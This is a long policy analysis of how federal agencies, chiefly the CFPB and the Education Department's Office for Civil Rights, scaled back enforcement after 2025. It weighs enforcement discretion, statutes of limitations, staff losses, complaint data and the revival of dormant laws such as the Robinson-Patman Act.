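The CFPB's leaders also say they are avoiding work that states and other federal regulators can do. Two sets of examiners at the same company cost taxpayers and the company more than one set does, and they may give conflicting instructions. The agency has therefore promised to supervise less where states have "ample" authority and use it.

According to the GAO, the CFPB has never defined "ample" or identified the companies it means, and supervision varies from state to state. A company might therefore lose its federal examiner without gaining a state one. The CFPB has also stopped taking part in joint examinations with states, although these are one way to avoid examining a company twice.

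The CFPB plans to shift its attention from nonbank companies back to the largest banks, which is odd for an agency worried about duplication. Another federal regulator already examines those banks' finances, while many nonbank lenders have no federal examiner except the CFPB. Some overlap may also be worthwhile. Before 2011, several federal agencies shared responsibility for consumer finance, and critics said oversight was weak because it was not a main job for any of them.

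### Choosing priorities and refusing to enforce

Many defenders of enforcement discretion accept that it has a limit. English kings once claimed the power to suspend a law or to excuse particular people from obeying it, and Parliament rejected both powers in 1689. Price argues that American presidents never had either power. Courts have also read the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully as a source of presidential control over enforcement, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Take Care Clause and Executive Discretion in the Enforcement of Law*.

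Price argues that officials may decline to act in particular cases, but may not exempt a whole category of offenders or promise in advance to ignore violations. Congress can widen or narrow this discretion. When full enforcement is impossible, officials may set priorities if they are trying to serve the statute's aims rather than their own. He admits that this condition depends more on an official's mindset than on any clear rule. Courts seldom examine whether officials have met it, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they generally leave decisions not to enforce to the agency.

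Presidents of both parties have strained the limit. Under George W. Bush, the EPA tried to exempt many changes at power plants from the Clean Air Act's permit requirements. A court struck down one of the exemptions in 2006, but for about a year and a half the agency apparently kept enforcing the law as if the exemption were valid. Barack Obama's administration postponed penalties on larger employers that failed to offer health insurance, and let insurers renew some plans that did not meet the new legal minimum. Price considers both delays improper, even though the officials responsible wanted the health law to succeed. He warns that a president who opposed a law could later use the same power against it.

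Obama's marijuana policy came closer to ordinary priority setting. In 2013, after Colorado and Washington legalized recreational use, the Justice Department told prosecutors to concentrate on eight federal concerns. It strongly suggested, but didn't promise, that it would leave growers alone if they followed state law and the state regulated them well. Price thinks this was just barely acceptable, since prosecutors needed their time for terrorism and fraud. Deferred action for immigrants who had arrived as children, which began in 2012, went further. It offered eligible people renewable two-year protection from deportation and permission to work. Most of them would have been low priorities for deportation anyway, but they would still have faced some risk, and the program removed it for a whole category of people whom the statute covered. Its defenders can point out that immigration officials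 had granted deferred action since at least the 1970s and that Congress had mentioned the practice in several statutes. Price doesn't think this amounted to permission for such a large program.

Non-enforcement can also reduce the pressure on Congress to fix a bad law. In February 2025 Donald Trump ordered a 180-day halt to new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, pointed out that this was not a total suspension, because the attorney general could make exceptions. Trump has called the act "a horrible law" that "should be changed", but neither of his administrations asked Congress to amend it, according to the legal site Just Security.

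The administration's treatment of TikTok is harder to defend. Congress had made it illegal for companies to provide certain services to the app. The attorney general told several of them in letters that they had not broken the law and could continue, and in some letters permanently gave up the government's claims against them. *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, compares this to the power that English kings lost. Unlike an ordinary decision not to sue, these letters were also meant to bind later administrations.

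By Price's standard, the CFPB's record is mixed. Putting mortgage fraud ahead of problems on peer-to-peer lending platforms is ordinary priority setting. Refusing to pursue any lending discrimination case without proof of intent looks more like a change of policy. However, the administration says some of the older enforcement was unconstitutional, and Price mostly leaves that kind of dispute aside. Vought's testimony makes the agency harder to defend. He said it still carried out its legal purpose, but also that he had sought to shrink it "to the maximum extent possible" and did not think it should exist in its current form.

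A staff shortage is a good reason to leave violations alone only if the executive branch didn't create it. Obama's Treasury Department excused employers from penalties partly because it couldn't identify violators without reports that it had not yet required employers to file. Price rejected that reasoning. It would be no better coming from an agency that laid off its examiners and then said it had too few. The lower funding cap is different because Congress voted for it.

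## The view that an unenforced law still has value

People who see value in an unenforced law can accept that cuts at the CFPB have hurt borrowers. They argue that repeal would be worse, because a later president would need a new vote in Congress to restore the protections, whereas enforcing a law still on the books only requires officials who are willing and able to do it.

American courts have long accepted that disuse does not cancel a law. In 1950 a cafeteria in Washington, D.C., refused to serve Mary Church Terrell, a Black civil-rights campaigner. City laws from 1872 and 1873 prohibited restaurants from refusing customers because of their race, but nobody had enforced them for generations. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the 1873 law was still valid because failing to enforce a law does not repeal it. Washington's restaurants therefore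 had to serve Black customers eleven years before Congress imposed the same duty nationally, though the city's Black residents had gone without that protection for most of the previous eighty years.

### The return of the Robinson-Patman Act

A more recent revival involves a law meant to protect small shops. In the 1930s, independent grocers complained that chain stores were using their size to get discounts that nobody else could. Congress responded in 1936 with the Robinson-Patman Act, which bars a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods where this may harm competition. Sellers can defend a price difference by showing that it reflects real cost savings or that they were matching a competitor's offer.

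The FTC brought 1,395 complaints under the Act between 1937 and 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FTC Revives Enforcement of the Robinson-Patman Act* (2025). It then brought five under Ronald Reagan, none under George H. W. Bush and one under Bill Clinton. Officials had come to think the law did harm. A Justice Department report in 1977 found that enforcing it had raised prices and encouraged competitors to coordinate. A commission created by Congress later recommended repeal, but Congress left the Act in place.

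In December 2024 the FTC used the Robinson-Patman Act again, suing Southern Glazer's, the largest American distributor of wine and spirits, for charging independent stores far more than large chains. On January 17, 2025, three days before the inauguration, it authorized a second suit, against PepsiCo. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, voted against both suits and then became chairman. In May the commission voted 3–0 to drop the PepsiCo case. The dismissal was without prejudice, as Weil's *Is RPA Enforcement Dead* noted, so the agency can sue again.

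In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called the PepsiCo suit "purely political" and said that the agency had no evidence for its main allegations, but he also called the Act a valid law that the FTC is constitutionally obliged to enforce. He had already criticized the government for long refusing to enforce the Act because it disagreed with the Act's policy. In his view, officials may set priorities but may not suspend a law, which is close to the line that Price draws.

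The Southern Glazer's case continued after the change of administration. A court refused to dismiss it in April 2025, and the company settled on October 2, 2026, as Durbin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's over claim it discriminated against smaller alcohol*. The order covers sales to the five largest chains in 26 states, and an independent monitor will check the company's records for six years. It still needed a judge's approval when Shanken News Daily's *Southern Glazer’s, FTC Settlement Terms Announced* (2026) described its terms. If the company repeatedly charges an independent store more than a nearby chain, and the difference exceeds $5,000 in a year, it can remedy this by paying the store one and a half times the difference. A store overcharged by $8,000 would get $12,000. By Stigler's arithmetic, that removes the profit only if the monitor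 catches at least two-thirds of the overcharging.

It isn't clear how much the order will change. Southern Glazer's admitted nothing and does not expect to alter its pricing materially. Ferguson still thought the company could have justified most of the price differences. Within a week the FTC had also obtained changes to an agreement between the T-shirt maker Gildan and a distributor, according to *FTC Secures Fair Pricing Protections in Action Against Major Wholesale T-Shirt Distributors* (2026). NCPA's *FTC settlement revives key competition law, but there’s more to be done* (2026) reports that a coalition of independent businesses welcomed the alcohol settlement but wanted the next case to target the chains that demand special prices. So far the revival has produced two results against sellers and one abandoned case, compared with roughly forty complaints a year in the decades when the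 FTC actively enforced the law.

The effort was also slow, taking almost as long as a presidential term from first inquiries to settlement. The FTC investigated Southern Glazer's for nearly two years before suing, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FTC Targets Price Discrimination With New Robinson-Patman Act Lawsuit* (2024). A judge paused the case in October 2025 because FTC lawyers could not work without money from Congress, according to MLex's *Stay of US FTC's case against Southern Glazer's extended through Dec. 8* (2025). MLex also reported that the trial would have begun in October 2027 without a settlement.

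The law that the FTC revived had changed somewhat since the agency stopped using it, because private suits had continued. In 1993 the Supreme Court used one to make it much harder for a seller's own rivals to win. The protection for small retailers survived better. In 2006 the Court reaffirmed that a store can prove harm by showing that a competitor received substantial discounts over a long period. Without private cases to keep that rule in use, the FTC might have had less to revive.

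### Suing in 2029 over a violation in 2025

A company that breaks the law usually remains liable even if the current president decides not to sue, so it has to consider who might be in office later.

How long the company can face a claim depends on the statute. Suppose it broke the law on June 2, 2025, and officials appointed by the next president, who takes office on January 20, 2029, are ready to act on March 1 of that year. The table shows what would be left of the claim if this was the company's only violation and it never agreed to extend the deadline.

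| Law and who must act | Time limit | Deadline | Still open on March 1, 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, consumer | One year from the violation | June 2026 | No |
| Truth in Lending Act, borrower | One year, or three for certain mortgage violations | June 2026 or June 2028 | No |
| Fair Housing Act, injured person suing in court | Two years, not counting time the housing department spends on a complaint | June 2027 | Usually not |
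| Fair Credit Reporting Act, consumer | Two years from discovery, and at most five from the violation | June 2027 to June 2030 | Only if the consumer discovered it in March 2027 or later |
| Consumer Financial Protection Act (unfair, deceptive or abusive practices), CFPB | Three years from discovery | June 2028 or later | Only if the CFPB discovered it in March 2026 or later |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (job discrimination), worker | 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 in most states | November 2025 or March 2026 | Only if the worker filed in time |
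| Section 1981 (intentional race discrimination in contracts, including jobs), injured person | Four years | June 2029 | Yes, for three months |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (lending discrimination), applicant or government | Five years | June 2030 | Yes |

Debt collectors thus have little to fear from the next administration over what they did in 2025, but lenders that discriminated that year have a good deal to fear. A five-year limit leaves the next administration at least a year to sue over any violation committed during a single presidential term. But if an investigation takes as long as the one into Southern Glazer's, claims over violations from the start of the term will expire before anyone files. Two lenient terms in a row would outlast even a five-year limit.

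Where the time limit for suing starts at discovery, an agency's neglect can postpone the deadline. If the CFPB has stopped examining a company, it may not discover a violation until 2029, and it would then have until 2032 to sue. The company would reply that the agency should have learned of the problem earlier, perhaps from complaints. In employment cases, the most important step is the worker's filing of a charge. Once a worker has filed in time, the EEOC faces no fixed deadline for suing, as the Supreme Court held in *Occidental Life Insurance Co. v. EEOC* (1977). A worker who hears that the agency has lost interest and so doesn't file may lose the claim for good.

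These limits apply only to old violations. A lender that is still overcharging people in 2029 commits a new violation each time. New officials can sue over the recent ones even under a one-year limit, but they can't recover the money that earlier victims lost.

### Obedience without punishment

Some people obey laws that nobody enforces. Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offenses such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported obeying more, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their own sense of right and wrong mattered even more. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and its findings about individuals may not apply to companies, such as lenders setting loan prices.

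The law professor Richard McAdams gives a different explanation, which does not require anyone to respect the law. In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), he argues that law can change behavior by coordinating people's expectations and by giving them information. Two drivers who meet at a crossroads both want to avoid a crash. A rule about who goes first works without a police officer because each driver expects the other to follow it. A smoking ban can work similarly by making nonsmokers more willing to object, so that smokers who expect an objection put their cigarettes out.

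McAdams and Nadler (2005) tested the idea in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*. Pairs of volunteers played a game in which each wanted the other to back down, but both lost most if neither did. An outside message singled out one of the two outcomes in which only one player backed down. The message carried no reward or penalty, yet players tended to choose that outcome, even when they could see that a random device had picked it.

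Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk, 2007) found that turnout fell significantly when some Swiss cantons abolished compulsory voting, even though they had charged only a token fine for not voting. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) studied a Protestant church tax in Bavaria that people legally owed but the church never enforced. About a fifth paid at least the full amount, but most paid less than they owed.

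Coordination probably helps borrowers less than it helps nonsmokers, because discrimination in lending is usually hidden, while bystanders can see a lit cigarette. A driver who ignores the rule also risks a crash, whereas a lender that discriminates may lose nothing if no one finds out. But large companies employ lawyers to tell them what the law requires, and a statute that might be enforced again gives those lawyers an argument for complying. After the FTC dropped the PepsiCo case, Faegre Drinker's *FTC Drops Price Discrimination Lawsuit Against Pepsi* advised companies not to assume that the agency had returned to its earlier inactivity. That advice was about the risk of a lawsuit, though, so it would not have applied if the risk had disappeared.

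### What is lost while a law lies idle

Companies also learn from non-enforcement. When the FTC sued Southern Glazer's under the Robinson-Patman Act, the company replied that the government had not enforced the Act in decades because both political parties feared that enforcement would raise prices. The longer a rule goes unenforced, the more businesses arrange their contracts and prices as if it did not exist. Reviving it is then more disruptive and seems less fair, even to people who support the rule.

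Evidence can also disappear before the right to sue expires. Federal rules generally require a lender to keep a consumer's credit application for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. A lender that rejected someone in June 2025 could discard the file in July 2027, although the applicant could sue until June 2030. Private employers generally have to keep personnel records for only a year. A company must keep the relevant files longer if it faces an investigation or a charge, so when an agency opens no investigations, companies can discard files they would otherwise have had to keep. The application data that mortgage lenders report every year may still reveal a pattern, but it is hard to prove why a lender rejected one person without that person's file.

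A more serious worry is that officials will revive a law only against people they dislike. If nearly everyone has stopped obeying a rule, officials who want to punish somebody can probably find a violation. Robert Jackson, then attorney general, warned federal prosecutors in 1940 that with so many crimes on the books, a prosecutor could choose the person first and look for the offense afterwards. The Logan Act of 1799, which bars private citizens from negotiating with foreign governments in disputes with the United States, has produced two known indictments and no convictions. Officials still discussed using it against Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's first national security adviser, and Trump later said that the Democrat John Kerry should be prosecuted under it.

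Connecticut's 1879 ban on using contraceptives affected people unevenly. Drugstores sold them openly, but the state's birth-control clinics closed after a prosecution in 1939, and women who could not afford a private doctor lost the most. In 1961 the Supreme Court declined to rule on the ban, largely because the state rarely enforced it. Estelle Griswold and a doctor opened a clinic in New Haven that autumn, and the police arrested them within days. The Court struck down the ban in 1965. An unenforced law can therefore be harder to challenge than an enforced one, and it can still frighten the people officials are most likely to prosecute.

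Companies that claim such treatment have little chance in court. They generally have to show that officials spared others in the same position and singled them out for an improper reason, such as their race or their political speech. The ruling that helped Mary Church Terrell also makes it hard to argue as a defense that the law was long forgotten. Regular enforcement would reduce the danger, since officials who apply a rule to everyone have less room to choose their targets.

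### How long rebuilding takes

The case for waiting depends on somebody being able to enforce the law when it comes back into favor. The few available examples suggest that restoring this ability takes years. The EPA's workforce fell from about 13,100 in 1980 to 10,800 in 1983, and although hiring resumed under the same president, the workforce did not pass its 1980 level until 1987. When the Merit Systems Protection Board could decide appeals again in 2022, it had about 3,800 cases waiting and needed nearly three years to clear almost all of them.

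The CFPB grew quickly, helped by experienced staff it took over from other regulators, and had more than 1,300 employees in 2013, three years after Congress created it. An agency rebuilding after layoffs would have to persuade people it had recently dismissed to return, or train new ones, which is slow. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which examines many smaller banks, has generally needed about four years to train a recruit to be a fully qualified examiner. Trainees can help with examinations before then, but someone hired in the summer of 2029 would not qualify until after the next presidential term had ended.

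The number of staff lost also matters. A CFPB plan from April 2025, which the employees' union fought in court, would have cut the supervision division from 487 people to 50, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The agency's legal powers would have stayed the same, so a new director could have announced on the first day that examinations were resuming, but 50 people could not have carried out many of them. Reviving the law takes no vote, but paying for a larger staff might require one, because only Congress can raise the funding cap it lowered in 2025.

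## Consumer finance after the 2025 cuts

The CFPB stopped most of its work before it lost many of its staff. On February 3, 2025, two weeks after the inauguration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then the bureau's acting director, ordered staff to stop enforcement. Vought replaced him four days later. By February 10, he had told employees to stop supervising companies and then to stop all work unless they had written approval for an urgent task. These dates come from *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB.

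Most of the agency was idle until March 2, when its chief legal officer wrote that staff could and should do legally required work without asking first. By then the shutdown had disrupted the complaint system that Congress had ordered the agency to run. On February 11 the CFPB told the contractor behind its complaint database that it was ending the contract, and for more than two weeks complaints didn't reach the companies they were about. The employees who would have noticed were under orders not to work, so they found out only on March 3. The disruption contributed to a backlog of about 16,400 complaints that had to be routed by hand. In June 2026 about 17,100 such complaints were waiting, though new ones arrive constantly and only about 3,800 were more than 30 days old.

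### Fewer examinations, and gentler ones

In December 2026, GAO reported that the CFPB had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations because they did not fit its new priorities. Examinations resumed in spring 2026, according to a Reuters report that relied largely on unnamed people with knowledge of the work (Gillison, 2026, *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats*). The CFPB chose roughly 70 companies to examine that year, about half the usual number.

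More than half of the spring examinations ended in an "expedited review", meaning supervisors found at most minor lapses. Such reviews used to be rare because the CFPB tries to examine the companies that pose the greatest risk to consumers. Most examinations went on to a full review, in which lawyers analyze the violations and officials discuss whether to take action. Austin Hinkle, a former lawyer in the supervision division, told Gillison that either the leadership had picked the wrong companies or it was telling examiners to back off.

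A third possibility is that the companies were behaving well, and the numbers are too small to rule this out. If the CFPB spread 70 examinations evenly over the year, it would have done about 18 in the spring, and "more than half" could be ten companies. Still, examiners had reasons to be lenient. They must now begin each examination of a company by reading aloud a "humility pledge" to work collaboratively with it, and Reuters had earlier reported that a senior examiner warned staff of "most unpleasant" consequences if they were too aggressive. Vought told lawmakers in July that the agency was trying to do "as little damage as possible", which he distinguished from doing as little as possible.

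The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the CFPB, requires it to supervise large banks and several kinds of nonbank lender. But as the Federal Reserve OIG pointed out, the Act sets no minimum or expected range for the number of examinations or investigations, so it is hard to say how few examinations would be too few. An agency could say it is doing what Congress asked whether it examines 70 companies a year or 20.

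### One new case and many dropped ones

Enforcement has declined more steeply. From February 2025 to January 2026, the CFPB opened two investigations. By December 2026 it had brought one case since changing its priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year previously, according to GAO.

The new case ended with a $1 penalty, according to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers* (Kroll, 2026). The defendant, Synapse, had connected savings apps to banks and then gone bankrupt, leaving many customers unable to get their money. A penalty of any size allows the CFPB to compensate a company's victims from a fund of penalties that other companies have paid. The case may well have helped people, though it did nothing to deter a solvent company.

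Enforcement at the CFPB under Rohit Chopra, its director during the Biden administration, was comparable to earlier averages or below them, according to a November 2026 inspector general's report described by Bracken (2026) in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*. A House Republican had asked for the review of the agency's conduct under Chopra, and Victoria Dorfman, the CFPB's general counsel, accused the previous leadership of "harassing regulated businesses with impunity". House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026) presents the findings as proof that the agency was never rogue. They don't prove that, since an agency can bring an ordinary number of cases and still bring some bad ones. But they make it difficult to describe one case in almost two years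 as a return to normal, as defenders of the cuts might.

The CFPB also abandoned most of its existing cases. It had 34 under way on January 30, 2025. By August it had dropped 17 of them, 16 with prejudice, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026). By December 2026 the agency had dismissed or withdrawn from 57% of the cases, according to GAO. A dismissal with prejudice bars the agency from bringing the same claims again, so although the statutes remain in force, a future CFPB director will not have the option to refile that the FTC kept in the PepsiCo case.

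The suit over Zelle, a network for sending money instantly between bank accounts, was among them. In December 2024 the CFPB sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, and three of the banks that own it: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. It alleged that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million since 2017, that the network let known fraudsters keep opening accounts, and that the banks often dismissed people who asked for help. The defendants denied wrongdoing and had a serious argument, because federal law generally makes a bank refund a transfer that its customer didn't authorize, but scammers had tricked many Zelle users into sending the money themselves.

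The CFPB dismissed its case with prejudice in March 2025, before any court ruled on that argument. Customers can sue under the federal law on electronic transfers, but only within a year, so most who lost money before 2024 were already too late. They cannot sue under the federal ban on unfair practices in consumer finance, which only public officials can enforce. New York's attorney general sued Early Warning Services in August 2025. A later CFPB could probably challenge what the banks have done since the dismissal, but not recover the older losses.

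### How large the staff cuts are

Reported cuts to the CFPB's staff range from 40% to 88%. The percentages are based on different plans and different staff totals, and one measures actual departures.

| Reported cut | What it refers to | Starting total | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% or 88% | Layoff plan of April 2025, never carried out | 1,623 employees in April 2025 | About 200 |
| 67% | Layoff plan of 2026, not carried out | About 1,708 posts in January 2025 | 556 |
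| About half | The same 2026 plan | 1,174 staff, the figure in the 2026 litigation | 556 |
| Almost 40% | Actual departures from January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1,708 | About 1,029 |

The 2026 plan would eliminate 1,152 (67%) of the 1,708 posts that existed in January 2025, but many of those posts were already empty by the time the plan reached the courts. Cutting the staff from 1,174 to 556 would remove 618 people, or 53%. Measured against the roughly 1,029 who were left in July, the cut would be 46%. The administration can therefore say the layoffs affect about half the staff while its critics say two-thirds, and both figures are correct. Bracken wrote that the plan would cut "another 67%", which is wrong because a further 67% cut after the departures would leave about 340 people rather than 556.

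Banking Dive described terminations amounting to 88% of employees, but these were layoffs in the CFPB's first plan, which courts stopped. The agency's leaders still argue for a much smaller staff. They told a court that 200 people could do everything the law requires, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*.

All 679 departures that GAO counted were retirements or voluntary separations. A court order that forbids an agency to fire its examiners doesn't prevent them from leaving after the agency's leaders have closed the regional offices, reduced benefits and accused the staff of "thuggery". Voluntary departures may also cause the greatest loss of expertise, if the people with the best prospects elsewhere leave first.

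According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed OIG report outlines Trump administration efforts to scale back CFPB* (2026), the inspector general found that the attempted staff cuts had only a limited effect on operations because courts had paused them. The agency had more than 1,600 employees in April 2025 but hardly investigated anyone that year. At first, then, it had the capacity to enforce the law but lacked the will. Under Freeman and Jacobs's distinction, a new director could have reversed much of this lapse with a memo, but by July 2026 too many people had left for a memo to be enough.

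It is uncertain whether anyone will write one. Paoletta, who wrote the 2025 priorities memo, took over as acting director when Vought's term ended in August 2026 (Berry 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). In September a Senate committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director on a party-line vote (Williams 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). By October the layoff plan was on hold until the full Senate confirmed a director.

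### Other federal regulators

The FTC is a useful comparison because the same president appointed its leaders and it has also shrunk. Ferguson, its chairman, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the agency had begun the fiscal year with about 1,315 people and was heading for about 1,100, a cut of roughly 16%. Those people have to police mergers and monopolies as well as protect consumers. In 2024 the public sent the FTC and its partners 6.5 million reports, including reports of fraud that had cost people more than $12 billion. The FTC uses the reports to find patterns and shares them with other enforcers, but it does not try to resolve each one.

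The FTC nevertheless kept suing large companies. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle a 2023 case over how it enrolled people in Prime and made canceling difficult. The FTC also filed new consumer cases that year against Uber and Ticketmaster. In July 2026 the CFPB still had nearly as many people as the FTC had planned to keep to police most of the American economy. The comparison is rough, since many CFPB employees are examiners or handle complaints and couldn't take a company to court. But it is further evidence that a staff shortage doesn't explain why the CFPB brought only one case.

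The CFPB's argument that other federal regulators can cover for it has weakened. In December 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that its consumer examiners would request less information and that it would take enforcement action only over repeated violations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, has offered buyouts to 250 people, about a tenth of its staff, ABA Banking Journal reports. If both agencies do less, a company that loses its CFPB examiner will also get less scrutiny from other federal regulators.

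### What the CFPB would not tell its auditors

GAO published two reports on the CFPB in 2026, the first without the agency's help. On May 28, 2025, GAO asked the CFPB for documents and written answers by June 6. The CFPB refused to meet, citing lawsuits over its downsizing, but agreed to answer in writing. It then requested and received several extensions but did not answer. GAO replied that pending litigation does not limit GAO's legal right to information, and that the CFPB was probably including some of the same material in court filings.

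In a September 2025 letter, Paoletta called a draft of the GAO audit "biased and incomplete". He said that "hyper-partisan" Democrats had requested the audit, and that GAO had set arbitrary deadlines and relied on claims by people suing the agency. He also defended the downsizing, saying that the old CFPB had targeted industries it disliked, such as payday lending, and that Congress had endorsed a smaller agency by cutting its funding.

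Some of the CFPB's criticism of the GAO audit is fair. The five lawmakers who requested it were all Democrats, and GAO allowed only a day for comments on its first draft. But the CFPB later had more than three weeks to review the full report and didn't identify any errors. Its complaint about the use of court filings is even weaker, because GAO turned to public documents after the CFPB withheld its own.

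The inspector general had a similar experience. The acting director was unavailable, so the CFPB offered its chief legal officer. He declined to be interviewed while the lawsuits continued but offered to answer questions in writing once they ended.

The CFPB cooperated more with GAO on its second report, in December 2026, supplying documents and answering many questions. But it declined to discuss supervision trends. It also would not answer routine questions about how it maintains and analyzes its complaint data, and referred GAO to public information instead. Dorfman called GAO's account of this "misleading" and said it implied "a non-existent issue". GAO compared the data with published figures, looked for gaps and obvious errors, and judged the data reliable enough to show trends. Without answers, though, it couldn't check the CFPB's explanation for the largest trend.

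### Forty-three times as many complaints

The CFPB sent companies about 111,000 complaints about credit reports and similar consumer reports for a response in 2018, and 4.8 million in 2025, an increase of more than 4,200%. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) gives a total of 6.6 million complaints received on all subjects in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The agency sent about 5.4 million complaints on all subjects to companies in 2025.

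Complaints were already many times their 2018 level before the 2025 cuts began, so the non-enforcement that followed cannot have caused most of the rise. It might have contributed to the doubling between 2024 and 2025, if companies became less responsive and customers complained again, but the totals can't show whether it did.

GAO offers no explanation of its own but repeats the CFPB's, which is that filing a complaint has become much easier and, for some people, profitable. Besides credit repair firms, which sometimes hide their involvement, the CFPB points to social media influencers who tell followers to complain and AI agents that can submit complaints without a person filling in the form. It says the result includes many duplicate and fraudulent complaints. This explanation is plausible, but the CFPB also has a motive to offer it, because a surge in fake complaints reflects less badly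 on its leaders than a surge in real ones.

Complaints about matters other than credit reporting provide a partial check, because credit repair firms have little reason to file them. These complaints roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2025, to about 600,000. Complaints about credit reports grew far more, which fits the view that something specific to credit reporting drove most of the overall rise. The rise has continued despite the notices that the CFPB added to its portal in February 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, the agency sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints, about as many as in all of 2025.

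Outsiders will find it harder to tell which complaints are real. In the summer of 2026 the CFPB announced it would stop publishing narratives, the consumers' own descriptions of what happened, along with its charts of the data. It said they were often misleading and had little benefit, while consumer groups accused it of hiding corporate wrongdoing. The narratives were one of the few ways researchers could spot thousands of complaints with identical wording, the abuse the CFPB says it is worried about.

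### What consumers have lost

Activity at the CFPB has clearly fallen, but the harm to consumers is much less certain. GAO and the inspector general studied the agency's activity and did not estimate any losses from its absence.

The best-known estimates come from politicians. In February 2026 Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee put the cost at up to $19 billion, an earlier version of the $26.5 billion figure that Singleton disputed. Banking Dive reported that about $15 billion of the $19 billion came from the abandoned limits on late fees and overdraft fees, but neither rule had taken effect. Congress nullified the overdraft rule, and a court struck down the late-fee rule after the CFPB stopped defending it. Even if consumers would have saved every dollar, almost 80% of the estimate concerns protections that were removed from the law rather than left unenforced.

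The remaining $4 billion comes from lawsuits and settlements that the CFPB abandoned, and is closer to the cost of non-enforcement. The amount is plausible because the agency, by its own count, has returned $21 billion since 2011, or about $1.5 billion a year, so $4 billion is less than three years of its usual results. But the CFPB might have lost some of those cases, and some victims may yet recover money through other suits.

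Individual cases can show how harm happens, though they can't measure its extent. When Bilt, the rewards company for renters, changed its service in early 2026, some customers found their accounts frozen and their rent unpaid. Two political appointees at the CFPB contacted the company, according to Kroll, and appear to have accepted its assurance that it had solved the problem. In July Vought told Congress that Bilt had been "able to fix their issues". Weeks later a second failure affected its customers. Current and former CFPB officials told ProPublica that an ordinary investigation would have found the weaknesses in time. They can't know that, and they have an interest in defending the old methods. Still, the first promise of repayment looked like a quick success for the cooperative approach, but it plainly had not dealt with whatever caused the second failure.

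Much of any harm won't be visible yet. Examiners used to find improper car repossessions, unjustified fees and attempts to collect debts people did not owe, and they often got companies to correct them before most customers knew. Without examinations, such violations leave no public record until a customer sues or a later examiner finds them. One of the few early signs is the sharp drop in the share of complaints for which Experian reported giving relief, though this might partly reflect a change of labels.

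Researchers could run a better test by comparing how fees, refunds and complaints have changed since 2025 at banks above and below the $10 billion threshold for CFPB supervision, as Fuster and his colleagues did for mortgage lending. Ideally, they would use data from before December 2026, when the FDIC announced that it would be more lenient with many of the smaller banks too.

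## Civil rights enforcement after the 2025 cuts

In early 2025 the CFPB told its staff to stop working for a few weeks. The Education Department barred about half of its civil-rights staff from working for almost nine months while still paying them. In March 2025 it sent layoff notices to 299 of the roughly 575 people in its Office for Civil Rights, according to GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights*, published in January 2026. It also closed seven of the office's 12 regional branches, which investigate complaints against schools and colleges, and gave their cases to the other five.

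### Paid to stay at home

Courts temporarily blocked the layoffs, so the department had to keep paying these employees, but it didn't have to give them work. From March 21 to mid-December, their salaries and benefits cost between $28.5 million and $38 million. The range is wide because the department had told a court only that it was spending "nearly $1 million" a week. The department also let $14.2 million of the office's 2025 funding expire, according to its *Office for Civil Rights Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. That sum plus the cost of the paid leave up to early September equals about a quarter of the office's $140 million annual budget.

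The administration asked for $91 million for the Office for Civil Rights for fiscal 2026, but Congress again provided $140 million. Because Congress had not voted to shrink the office, it is a clearer case of structural deregulation than the CFPB, whose funding Congress did cut.

A second round of layoff notices in October 2025 would have left the office with about 60 people. Congress canceled that round when it ended the autumn's government shutdown, and the department withdrew the first in January 2026. By then at least 52 of the original 299 had left, and the department didn't tell GAO how many of the others returned. Officials said the office had kept up with its work without them. But in April Education Secretary Linda McMahon testified that it was trying to hire more people, according to *Education Department layoffs backfire*. Her department's 2027 budget request would pay for 271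 full-time posts, about half the 2025 number.

In June 2026 the administration announced that it was moving the office's duties to the Justice Department. Its stated aim was to "reduce federal bureaucracy", according to The College Fix's *Education Department to shift civil rights, special education duties to other agencies* (2026). Democratic congressman Bobby Scott has introduced a bill to move the office back.

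### What a dismissal means

Between March 11 and September 23, 2025, the Office for Civil Rights received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, dismissing 6,353 (90%) of the complaints it resolved. The office dismisses a complaint when it decides not to investigate, or to stop investigating, because the complaint doesn't meet its criteria. Its manual lists more than 15 reasons for dismissal, including that the facts don't suggest anyone broke a law the office enforces, or that the school has already fixed the problem. A dismissal therefore doesn't clear the school, nor does it always hurt the person who complained.

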